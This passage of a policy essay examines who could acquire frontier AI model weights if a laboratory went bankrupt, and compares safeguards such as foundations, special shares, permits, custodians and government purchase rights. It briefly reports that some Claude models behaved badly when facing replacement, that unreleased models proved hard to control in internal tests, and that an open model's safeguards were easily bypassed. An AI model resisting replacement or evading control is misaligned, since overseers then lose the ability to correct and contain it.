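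An open-weight model can also trail closed models by much more in the skill that matters than it does in general. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure, but The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) similarly matches Kimi K3's successor with a closed model from June, about five months before the open weights came out, a gap more than twice the 64 days in Raschka's general comparison.

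Extending a trend line is risky too. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) found that the gap on one popular index had been shrinking since 2024 and would reach zero on 3 December if the trend continued. But the average gap across 18 tests had stayed just under five months, and Dborin warned against relying on the single index. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

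All these estimates also measure only how long open-weight models took to reach scores they have already matched. They can't include the time it will take to match the newest closed models, which no open-weight model has done yet. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the Progress Index, well above Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337. AISI said in July that its estimate of four to seven months was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made.

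The same lead in months can mean a larger difference in ability when progress is faster. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of about 4.4 months from tests by the evaluator METR, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. Mozilla puts the doubling time for closed models at 5.5 months, so a lead of 4.4 months means tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lead would mean tasks about 2.8 times as long.

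### Whether free models make old weights harmless

One could argue, as with Character.AI, that a bankrupt laboratory's weights are no longer a concern once criminals can download a free model that matches them. If the free model really does match them, selling the old weights adds little danger, and a judge who blocked the sale would cost creditors money for almost no gain in safety.

The old weights could still do harm, because the free model may be dangerous too. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The argument is about how much extra harm a sale would cause, and it holds only if the free model is as good as the old weights at the attacker's particular task.

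It also assumes that companies will keep publishing strong models. According to Mozilla, Washington considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban could not stop Chinese developers from publishing, but they might stop anyway, for example because they want to charge for their best models or because Beijing orders them to. The best American alternative, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out. If Ergo had been the best free model in the world, the buyer in the 80-day example would have had a 95-day lead instead of none.

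The argument is weakest for models that a laboratory has never released. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees might exaggerate. But an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years, so outsiders can see at least some of the difference.

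The measured gaps leave out unreleased models, because the comparisons start when a closed model becomes public. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model four months before it would normally release it, and free models match its hacking skill six to seven months after that release date. If the laboratory filed for bankruptcy on the day it finished the model, and the sale took 80 days, the buyer would be seven to eight months ahead of free models.

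The lead could last even longer if the laboratory never meant to release the model, because other developers couldn't train their own models on its answers, as they can with a public model. This method is called distillation. AISI describes the months before free models catch up as preparation time for defenders who can already use the best closed systems. Defenders would be worse off with an unreleased model, because the buyer might be the only one outside the failed laboratory who had ever used it.

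For public models, the chance that a laboratory fails and the danger of its weights partly offset each other. If free models catch up quickly, laboratories lose customers and are more likely to fail, but their weights then add less to what is already freely available. Weights are more dangerous when free models fall behind, but their owner then has a better business and is less likely to have to sell them.

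This offset may disappear if laboratories keep their best models to themselves. Mills reports that people at both companies are debating whether to do so. A laboratory that did would still have to pay for training those models, but could earn money from them only indirectly, for example by selling products or research made with them. If that income fell short and the company went bankrupt, the unreleased weights could be the most valuable thing it had to sell.

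## Safeguards that could keep dangerous models from unvetted owners

If a frontier laboratory went bankrupt, no US law would require anyone to check an American buyer before it received the weights. Many safeguards that could fill this gap already exist for other risky assets, such as banks, casinos and nuclear reactors. The table lists the safeguards in roughly the order they would take effect. "None known" means nobody appears to have published a proposal for AI.

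| Safeguard | Who has proposed or used it for AI |
| --- | --- |
| Separate owner for the weights | None known; DeepMind's founders sought a nonprofit-like structure for their whole laboratory |
| Special voting rights | Anthropic uses them, though not specifically for insolvency |
| Wind-down plan | None known |
| Lenders' promises not to seize weights | None known |
| Duty to notify the government | The UK requires it for sales of some AI companies, but not for weights alone |
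| Checks on the people behind a bidder | Judge Shannon required one disclosure in the Character.AI case |
| Expert on models to advise the court | None known |
| Neutral custodian | None known for a sale |
| Security conditions on the buyer | The 2025 US export rule had some for storage abroad, but nobody enforced it |
| Permission to hold a dangerous model | Sam Altman and two senators proposed licences for developers in 2023 |
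| Special administration | None known |
| Government right to match the winning bid | None known |
| Destruction | State attorneys general and consumer groups have raised it over unlawfully obtained training data |

### Giving the weights a separate owner

A laboratory could transfer its weights to a foundation and receive a non-transferable licence to use them. If the laboratory then went bankrupt, its estate would include the licence but not the weights. Section 365(c) of the Bankruptcy Code would probably let the foundation refuse to license any buyer it distrusted.

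Banks do something similar when they sell mortgages to a separate company that has an independent director and almost no other business. The bank's creditors then can't normally reach the mortgages. But these structures can fail. In 2009 the American shopping-centre owner General Growth Properties took many such companies into bankruptcy with it, after replacing some of their independent managers. Lenders objected that the companies were not in financial trouble, but a New York judge let the cases continue.

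A foundation with its own trustees would be a safer owner of the weights than a subsidiary, because the laboratory's managers could not replace the trustees. The laboratory would have to transfer the weights while it was still financially healthy, or a bankruptcy trustee might reverse the transfer.

The foundation would also need some control over the files. It could encrypt the stored weights and keep the keys, but the laboratory has to decrypt the weights to run the model. The laboratory's engineers, and later a bankruptcy trustee, could therefore copy them unless the foundation also controlled the machines.

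### Anthropic's special shares

Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, has two special shares that make it hard for an outsider to buy control. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one and uses it to elect a majority of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested experts in fields such as AI safety and national security.

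The seven founders hold the other special share through a company they own. This share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust's share has no expiry date, but the founders' share lapses once the number of founders in their company has been below three for 90 days. Until then, a buyer could buy every share on the stock market and still not control Anthropic.

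*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) says that before the listing, Anthropic had to tell the trust in advance if it planned to transfer a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. This requirement was unusually close to a safeguard for weights because it gave the trustees time to object, though they would presumably have had to stop the transfer through the directors they had elected. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) says that the trust can block important decisions, but that its share carries no vote on ordinary shareholder matters.

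A committee of Anthropic's board can reject the trust's choice for one of the trust's four seats and let employees decide, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). The trust can therefore be sure of only three of the seven seats. Mowshowitz similarly concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Under the trust's original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust as Anthropic's lawyers, call this "a kind of failsafe" for investors. Investors who feared losing their money might use such a power just when a distrusted buyer made the best offer.

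### What happens to those shares in a bankruptcy

Both special shares would still have some effect in Chapter 11. The existing board normally stays in charge, and shareholders can usually keep electing directors unless a court finds that they are abusing that power. The directors recommend a buyer, and judges tend to defer to them. The trust could therefore have real influence over who gets the weights.

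But the directors would owe a duty to the estate to get a good price. A section 363 sale needs the judge's approval but not a shareholder vote, so the founders' 50.1% would give them little power over it. If the case moved to Chapter 7, a trustee would replace the board.

The shares might not survive a reorganisation either. Section 1123(a)(6) of the Bankruptcy Code requires the reorganised company's charter to ban non-voting shares and distribute votes appropriately among its classes of stock. Anthropic has non-voting shares, held mainly by business partners such as Amazon and Google, and its two special shares carry great power but no claim on profits. Creditors about to become its owners would have good grounds to object to both kinds of share.

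### Plans for an orderly failure

Large US banks must give regulators plans, often called living wills, for failing in an orderly way. A similar plan for an AI laboratory could give a bankruptcy trustee without engineers a starting point by listing every copy of the weights, who holds the keys and which buyers the government has already checked.

The plan would also need money. In the hypothetical auction between a vetted and an unknown buyer, running and guarding the model cost $10 million a month, or $60 million for six months. The laboratory could put this money in a trust that its creditors cannot reach, much as the owners of US nuclear plants already set money aside to dismantle their reactors.

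Plans written years before a failure may not work. In 2016 US regulators found inadequate plans at five of the eight largest banks. A bankruptcy judge also does not have to follow a bank's plan. But regulators can act while a bank is still healthy. When Wells Fargo did not fix its plan, they temporarily barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank businesses. No agency has similar power over AI laboratories, though the outside auditors that six companies have agreed to hire could ask to see a plan.

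### Lenders who take the money but not the files

A lender can take a claim on the money from selling an asset without any right to the asset itself. US lenders usually do this with broadcasting licences, which they cannot seize and sell on their own. A lender can also hold a mortgage on a nuclear reactor but cannot take possession without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If lenders accepted the same terms for model weights, a default would not give them the files.

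Lenders may also take over the machines that hold the weights. If xAI defaults on a $5 billion loan, its lenders can take over its Colossus data centre near Memphis and rent the chips to other AI companies until they recover the money (McNulty, 2026, *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*). Anthropic has agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, apparently the same site, so its weights could end up on machines controlled by lenders to whom it owes nothing. An agreement not to seize weights should also give their owner time to erase the machines before a lender takes them over.

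Some lenders might readily agree to this. Broadcom has committed to accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic instead of cash rent for chips (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), and it bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Broadcom can probably find another use for chips more easily than for another company's model, and a leak would reduce the value of its Anthropic shares. A small laboratory with nothing to pledge except its weights would find it harder to get a loan.

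### Telling the government and naming the owners

Governments could require a laboratory to notify them when it files for bankruptcy, defaults on a loan secured by model weights, or agrees to sell or license a dangerous model. The closest precedent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule for companies that hold radioactive material. Notice matters most for foreclosures and private licences, because bankruptcy filings are already public.

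A company that can't pay its staff may forget to notify anyone, so the duty to notify should also fall on the lender and the buyer, who have money and lawyers. Congress would have to choose an agency to receive the notices. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, would be a sensible choice.

The agency would then need to know who was buying. The disclosure in the Character.AI case depended on one judge's decision and did not cover the investors in the fund behind Smirks and Pangs. Public records would not have identified those investors, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to it.

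New Jersey checks casino owners much more thoroughly. Its regulators investigate owners and senior managers and can refuse them a licence. In December 2007 they refused to renew the licence of the Tropicana in Atlantic City, and a retired judge took charge of the casino while he looked for a buyer. The owner went bankrupt the next year. Lenders led by the investor Carl Icahn bought the casino in exchange for $200 million of the debt they were owed, but needed the regulators' approval to run it.

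This case shows that a regulator can control who takes over an asset in a bankruptcy, even when the buyer is a lender. The process also took more than two years. A casino keeps much of its value for that long, but a model six months ahead of its competitors would not. The government would therefore have to vet likely buyers before a laboratory failed, then check only for changes when the auction began.

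### An expert for the judge

The Bankruptcy Code provides for a privacy ombudsman when a company sells personal data, and for a patient care ombudsman when a hospital goes bankrupt. Congress could add a similar role for an expert on dangerous models. The expert would find out what the model could do without its safeguards, inspect each serious bidder's security and report to the judge in private, because a public report on the model's hacking skill might attract buyers who want to misuse it.

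A court might be able to appoint someone similar under existing law. In a Chapter 11 case with more than $5 million of certain unsecured debts, the court must appoint an examiner if a creditor or the US Trustee asks for one. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware confirmed this in 2024, in the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Examiners usually investigate suspected misconduct, but the Bankruptcy Code also lets them investigate the company's assets and other relevant matters. The US Trustee could ask for an examiner who understands computer security.

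An expert can't stop a sale, and in the 23andMe case Judge Walsh did not follow the ombudsman's advice to require customers' consent. But a judge who wants to reject a high bid needs evidence, and nobody else in the case has a duty to provide it. The expert would also need enough time to test a frontier model and inspect several bidders, and the 13 days that Character.AI's privacy ombudsman had before the auction would be very little.

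### A custodian, as with TikTok

A neutral custodian could hold the weights during a sale, so that neither the failing company nor the bidders controlled them. It could also keep them after the sale and run the model for the new owner, who would receive the income but not the weights.

The arrangement for TikTok in the United States comes close to this. In January 2026 a joint venture, mostly owned by non-Chinese investors, took over the app's American data and security. The software company Oracle hosts American users' data and the recommendation algorithm in its US cloud, and checks whether the venture follows the national security terms. TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, kept 19.9%.

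Oracle has much more at stake than a neutral custodian should. It has to report on a joint venture of which it owns 15%, and it earns money from hosting the app. Most companies that could run a frontier model would have similar conflicts of interest. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all own parts of AI laboratories, and SpaceX has its own laboratory.

A US national laboratory might be a better choice. The Department of Energy's laboratories have large computers and long experience guarding nuclear weapons secrets. But this would put a commercial model in government hands, and customers might reasonably worry about who could read their conversations. A laboratory could avoid that worry by storing the weights only until the sale and never running the model.

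### Conditions on the buyer

A judge or regulator could approve a buyer on condition that it meets a stated level of security, allows inspections and asks permission before reselling the weights. CFIUS makes foreign buyers accept similar conditions and can fine those who break them. In 2024 it disclosed a $60 million fine against T-Mobile, which had failed to prevent or promptly report unauthorised access to sensitive data.

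A fine like that might not deter a newly formed company. The estate would probably have shut down by the time anyone discovered a breach, so nobody would have much reason to supervise the buyer. The buyer should therefore have to meet the conditions before receiving any files, and put down a large deposit that it would lose if it later broke the conditions. A government agency would have to do the inspections.

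The bidding rules should also include the conditions from the start. Character.AI's contract form left out the states' conditions, so the states had to argue for protections after a bidder had set its price. If bidders know the conditions in advance, they can include the cost in their offers, and the judge does not have to risk losing the only buyer by imposing them later.

### Permission to hold a dangerous model

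In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the development of AI models above a certain level of capability. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a licensing plan that September. Both proposals targeted developers, but a company that buys a model's weights may never train or release anything. To control a sale, a law would have to require permission to possess the weights.

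The United States already has such a system for the most dangerous germs and toxins. A laboratory that wants to work with anthrax must register, the FBI checks the people who will handle it, and officials must approve each transfer beforehand. Germs are a better comparison for weights than reactors are, because someone with a small sample can make more.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating a frontier developer as a whole instead of model by model, because some risks, such as insiders sabotaging safety systems, have little to do with a particular model's properties. This approach makes sense for a company that trains models but could easily miss an investment fund that buys a model. A rule on who may possess a model therefore has to depend at least partly on what the model can do.

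The government would also have to keep changing the threshold, because requiring a permit for weights does little good when anyone can download an equally dangerous model. Congress could let the requirement lapse once independent tests showed that a freely available model matched the restricted one in dangerous skills such as hacking.

A permit system also depends on people applying. Nobody had licensed the warehouse in Reedley, and officials found it by accident. Model weights are easier to trace at first, because only a few companies can train a frontier model and the government knows who they are. The government could require these companies to report each transfer, which would make the first sale hard to hide. A second sale by a dishonest buyer would be much harder to detect.

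### Special administration and a right to buy

British law has special insolvency procedures for companies whose sudden closure would hurt the public. When the energy supplier Bulb failed in November 2021, it had more than 1.5 million customers. Its special administrators had to put keeping the energy supply going ahead of creditors' interests, and the government lent them billions of pounds. Octopus Energy took over the business about a year later.

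A similar procedure for frontier laboratories would make security the administrator's first duty and the sale price the second. The administrator could then turn down a high bid from a careless buyer without having to show that this helped creditors. There is precedent for separate insolvency rules for an unusual kind of company, since the United States already handles failed banks through the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation instead of the ordinary bankruptcy courts. The government would probably have to pay for the procedure, because an insolvent laboratory couldn't afford months of extra security.

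The government could also have a right to buy the weights at the auction price. The French state has this right for works of art sold at public auction. It can take the winning bidder's place at the same price, so the seller gets the same amount, and it has 15 days to confirm. A similar right over weights would let the government block a worrying buyer without proving that the buyer was dangerous.

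Bidders may be less willing to spend money studying a model if the state can take it from them at the last moment. The state could pay the winning bidder a fee when it does this, as bankrupt companies already do when someone outbids the stalking horse, the bidder whose initial offer sets the minimum price.

### Destroying the weights

If no suitable owner wants the weights, erasing them is an option. The FTC has made companies destroy models built with unlawfully obtained data, but it has no general power to order a model destroyed just because it is dangerous. A bankrupt laboratory would rarely erase its best model voluntarily, since its creditors would get nothing for it.

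Deleting a model also works only if every copy is deleted. In 2014, staff clearing a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, although by international agreement only two laboratories in the world were supposed to have any. A forgotten backup of a model could turn up in the same way, and it would stay usable without refrigeration.

Anthropic, by contrast, promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It reasons that some users are attached to old models and that researchers can still learn from them. It also considers it possible, though speculative, that models have preferences that matter morally. The company cites safety as well, because in tests some Claude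 models behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, says that Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights goes beyond anything at other AI laboratories. Anthropic has also begun to apply its wider policy on retiring models. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

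Anthropic's promise does not mention a sale or insolvency. If Anthropic failed, the promise would end with the company, just when a new owner might be taking over the files. Even before then, users and models would have no obvious way to enforce it. But because of the promise, the estate would have years of old weights to sell, including those of powerful internal models Anthropic had decided not to release.

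Weights can be preserved without going to a buyer. An archive could store one encrypted copy offline and split the key among several institutions, so that none of them could open it alone. Everyone else would erase their copies. The model could still be run again someday, which is most of what Anthropic's promise is meant to protect. This arrangement would raise no money for creditors, and an archive holding the only copy of a dangerous model would be an obvious target for thieves.

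### Who would bear the cost

Nearly every safeguard that excludes a bidder can lower the sale price. Banks can respond by charging more interest, but former employees and people injured by the company's products never chose to lend it money. A family suing a failed chatbot company could receive less if the judge turned down the highest bid. The fairest solution is for the government to pay the difference, since the public benefits from keeping a dangerous model secure.

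Lenders would have a stronger complaint if a new law made their existing collateral nearly worthless. In 1982 the US Supreme Court avoided a similar constitutional problem by reading a bankruptcy reform as not applying to property claims that predated it. Congress could apply new restrictions only to later loans, but this would leave weights that are already pledged unprotected for years.

Laboratories would also pay more to borrow. If Anthropic drew all $42 billion of Broadcom's notes at one extra percentage point of interest, it would pay an additional $420 million a year to start with. It could afford that on annualised revenue of $68 billion. A small laboratory that borrowed $300 million at three extra points would pay another $9 million a year, nearly a month's running and guarding costs in the invented case. The rules might therefore make the smallest laboratories slightly more likely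 to fail.

Safeguards could also help the largest companies. If buyers must have excellent security, the approved list may consist mostly of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and a few laboratories. Competition authorities already worry about these companies' power. A new company can be a good buyer too. TTAM had only just formed when it bid for 23andMe, but it planned to keep the staff and promised customers more than the law required.

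Regulators could reduce this problem by letting a small buyer rent secure facilities instead of building them. The buyer would own the business while an approved company held the weights. But most companies able to provide such facilities are the same large ones, so this would protect competition among model owners more than among cloud providers.

The most difficult objection to permits, custodians and purchase rights is state control of models, since all three would give officials power over companies they may dislike. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models within hours, without an interagency review. Earlier, the Pentagon had told contractors to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A government could use a permit system to punish a laboratory or steer a valuable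 model to a political ally. It could also buy a model for surveillance or cyberattacks.

Congress could require written reasons, short deadlines and a right of appeal to a court. It could also make the government resell any weights it bought, or lock them away, within a fixed period. These rules would help against open favouritism but would be less effective against secret use, because the government, like any other holder, could keep a copy and nobody could prove that it hadn't.

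### The two bids again

In the invented auction, the vetted company bid $400 million and the unknown company bid $450 million. The first $350 million would cover the costs of the case and repay the secured lender, and unsecured creditors, who are owed $1 billion, would share the rest. The table shows what would happen under three of the safeguards if the laboratory recommended the higher bid and the judge approved it.

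| | No safeguard | Bidders must name their owners | Buyer needs a permit | Government can match the winning bid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who gets the weights | Unknown company | The same company, if its owners agree to be named | Vetted company | Government, which resells to the vetted company |
| Price the estate receives | $450 million | $450 million | $400 million | $450 million |
| Left for unsecured creditors | $100 million | $100 million | $50 million | $100 million |
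| Payment per dollar of their claims | 10 cents | 10 cents | 5 cents | 10 cents |
| Public money spent on the purchase, after resale | None | None | None | $50 million |

Requiring bidders to name their owners changes who wins only if the owners have something to hide. A criminal or a foreign government might withdraw, and the vetted company would then win at $400 million. But an honest investor with poor security would disclose its name and still get the weights.

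A permit requirement would keep the weights from the unknown company if it couldn't get a permit before the auction. But the requirement would also halve what the unsecured creditors receive, and they could lose more. If the vetted company knew that nobody else was eligible, it might cut its offer to $350 million, which would pay only the costs of the case and the secured lender. The lender could bid its own debt to keep the price up, but it too would need a permit to take the weights.

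The government's right to match the bid works best here. The government would buy the model for $450 million and resell it to the vetted company for $400 million, losing $50 million plus the cost of guarding the weights in between. The creditors would get as much as they would have from the unknown buyer. The public would lose more if the vetted company lowered its offer after the government bought the weights.

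Creditors might also try to exploit the government's right to match bids. An ally of theirs could bid $600 million without wanting the model, hoping that officials would match the bid out of fear of letting it win. The court could discourage this by requiring a large deposit and holding the bidder to its offer if the government declined to match it. An unknown buyer rich enough to accept that risk could still push up the price. If the government copied the French rule, officials would have 15 days to decide whether keeping the model safe was worth the price.
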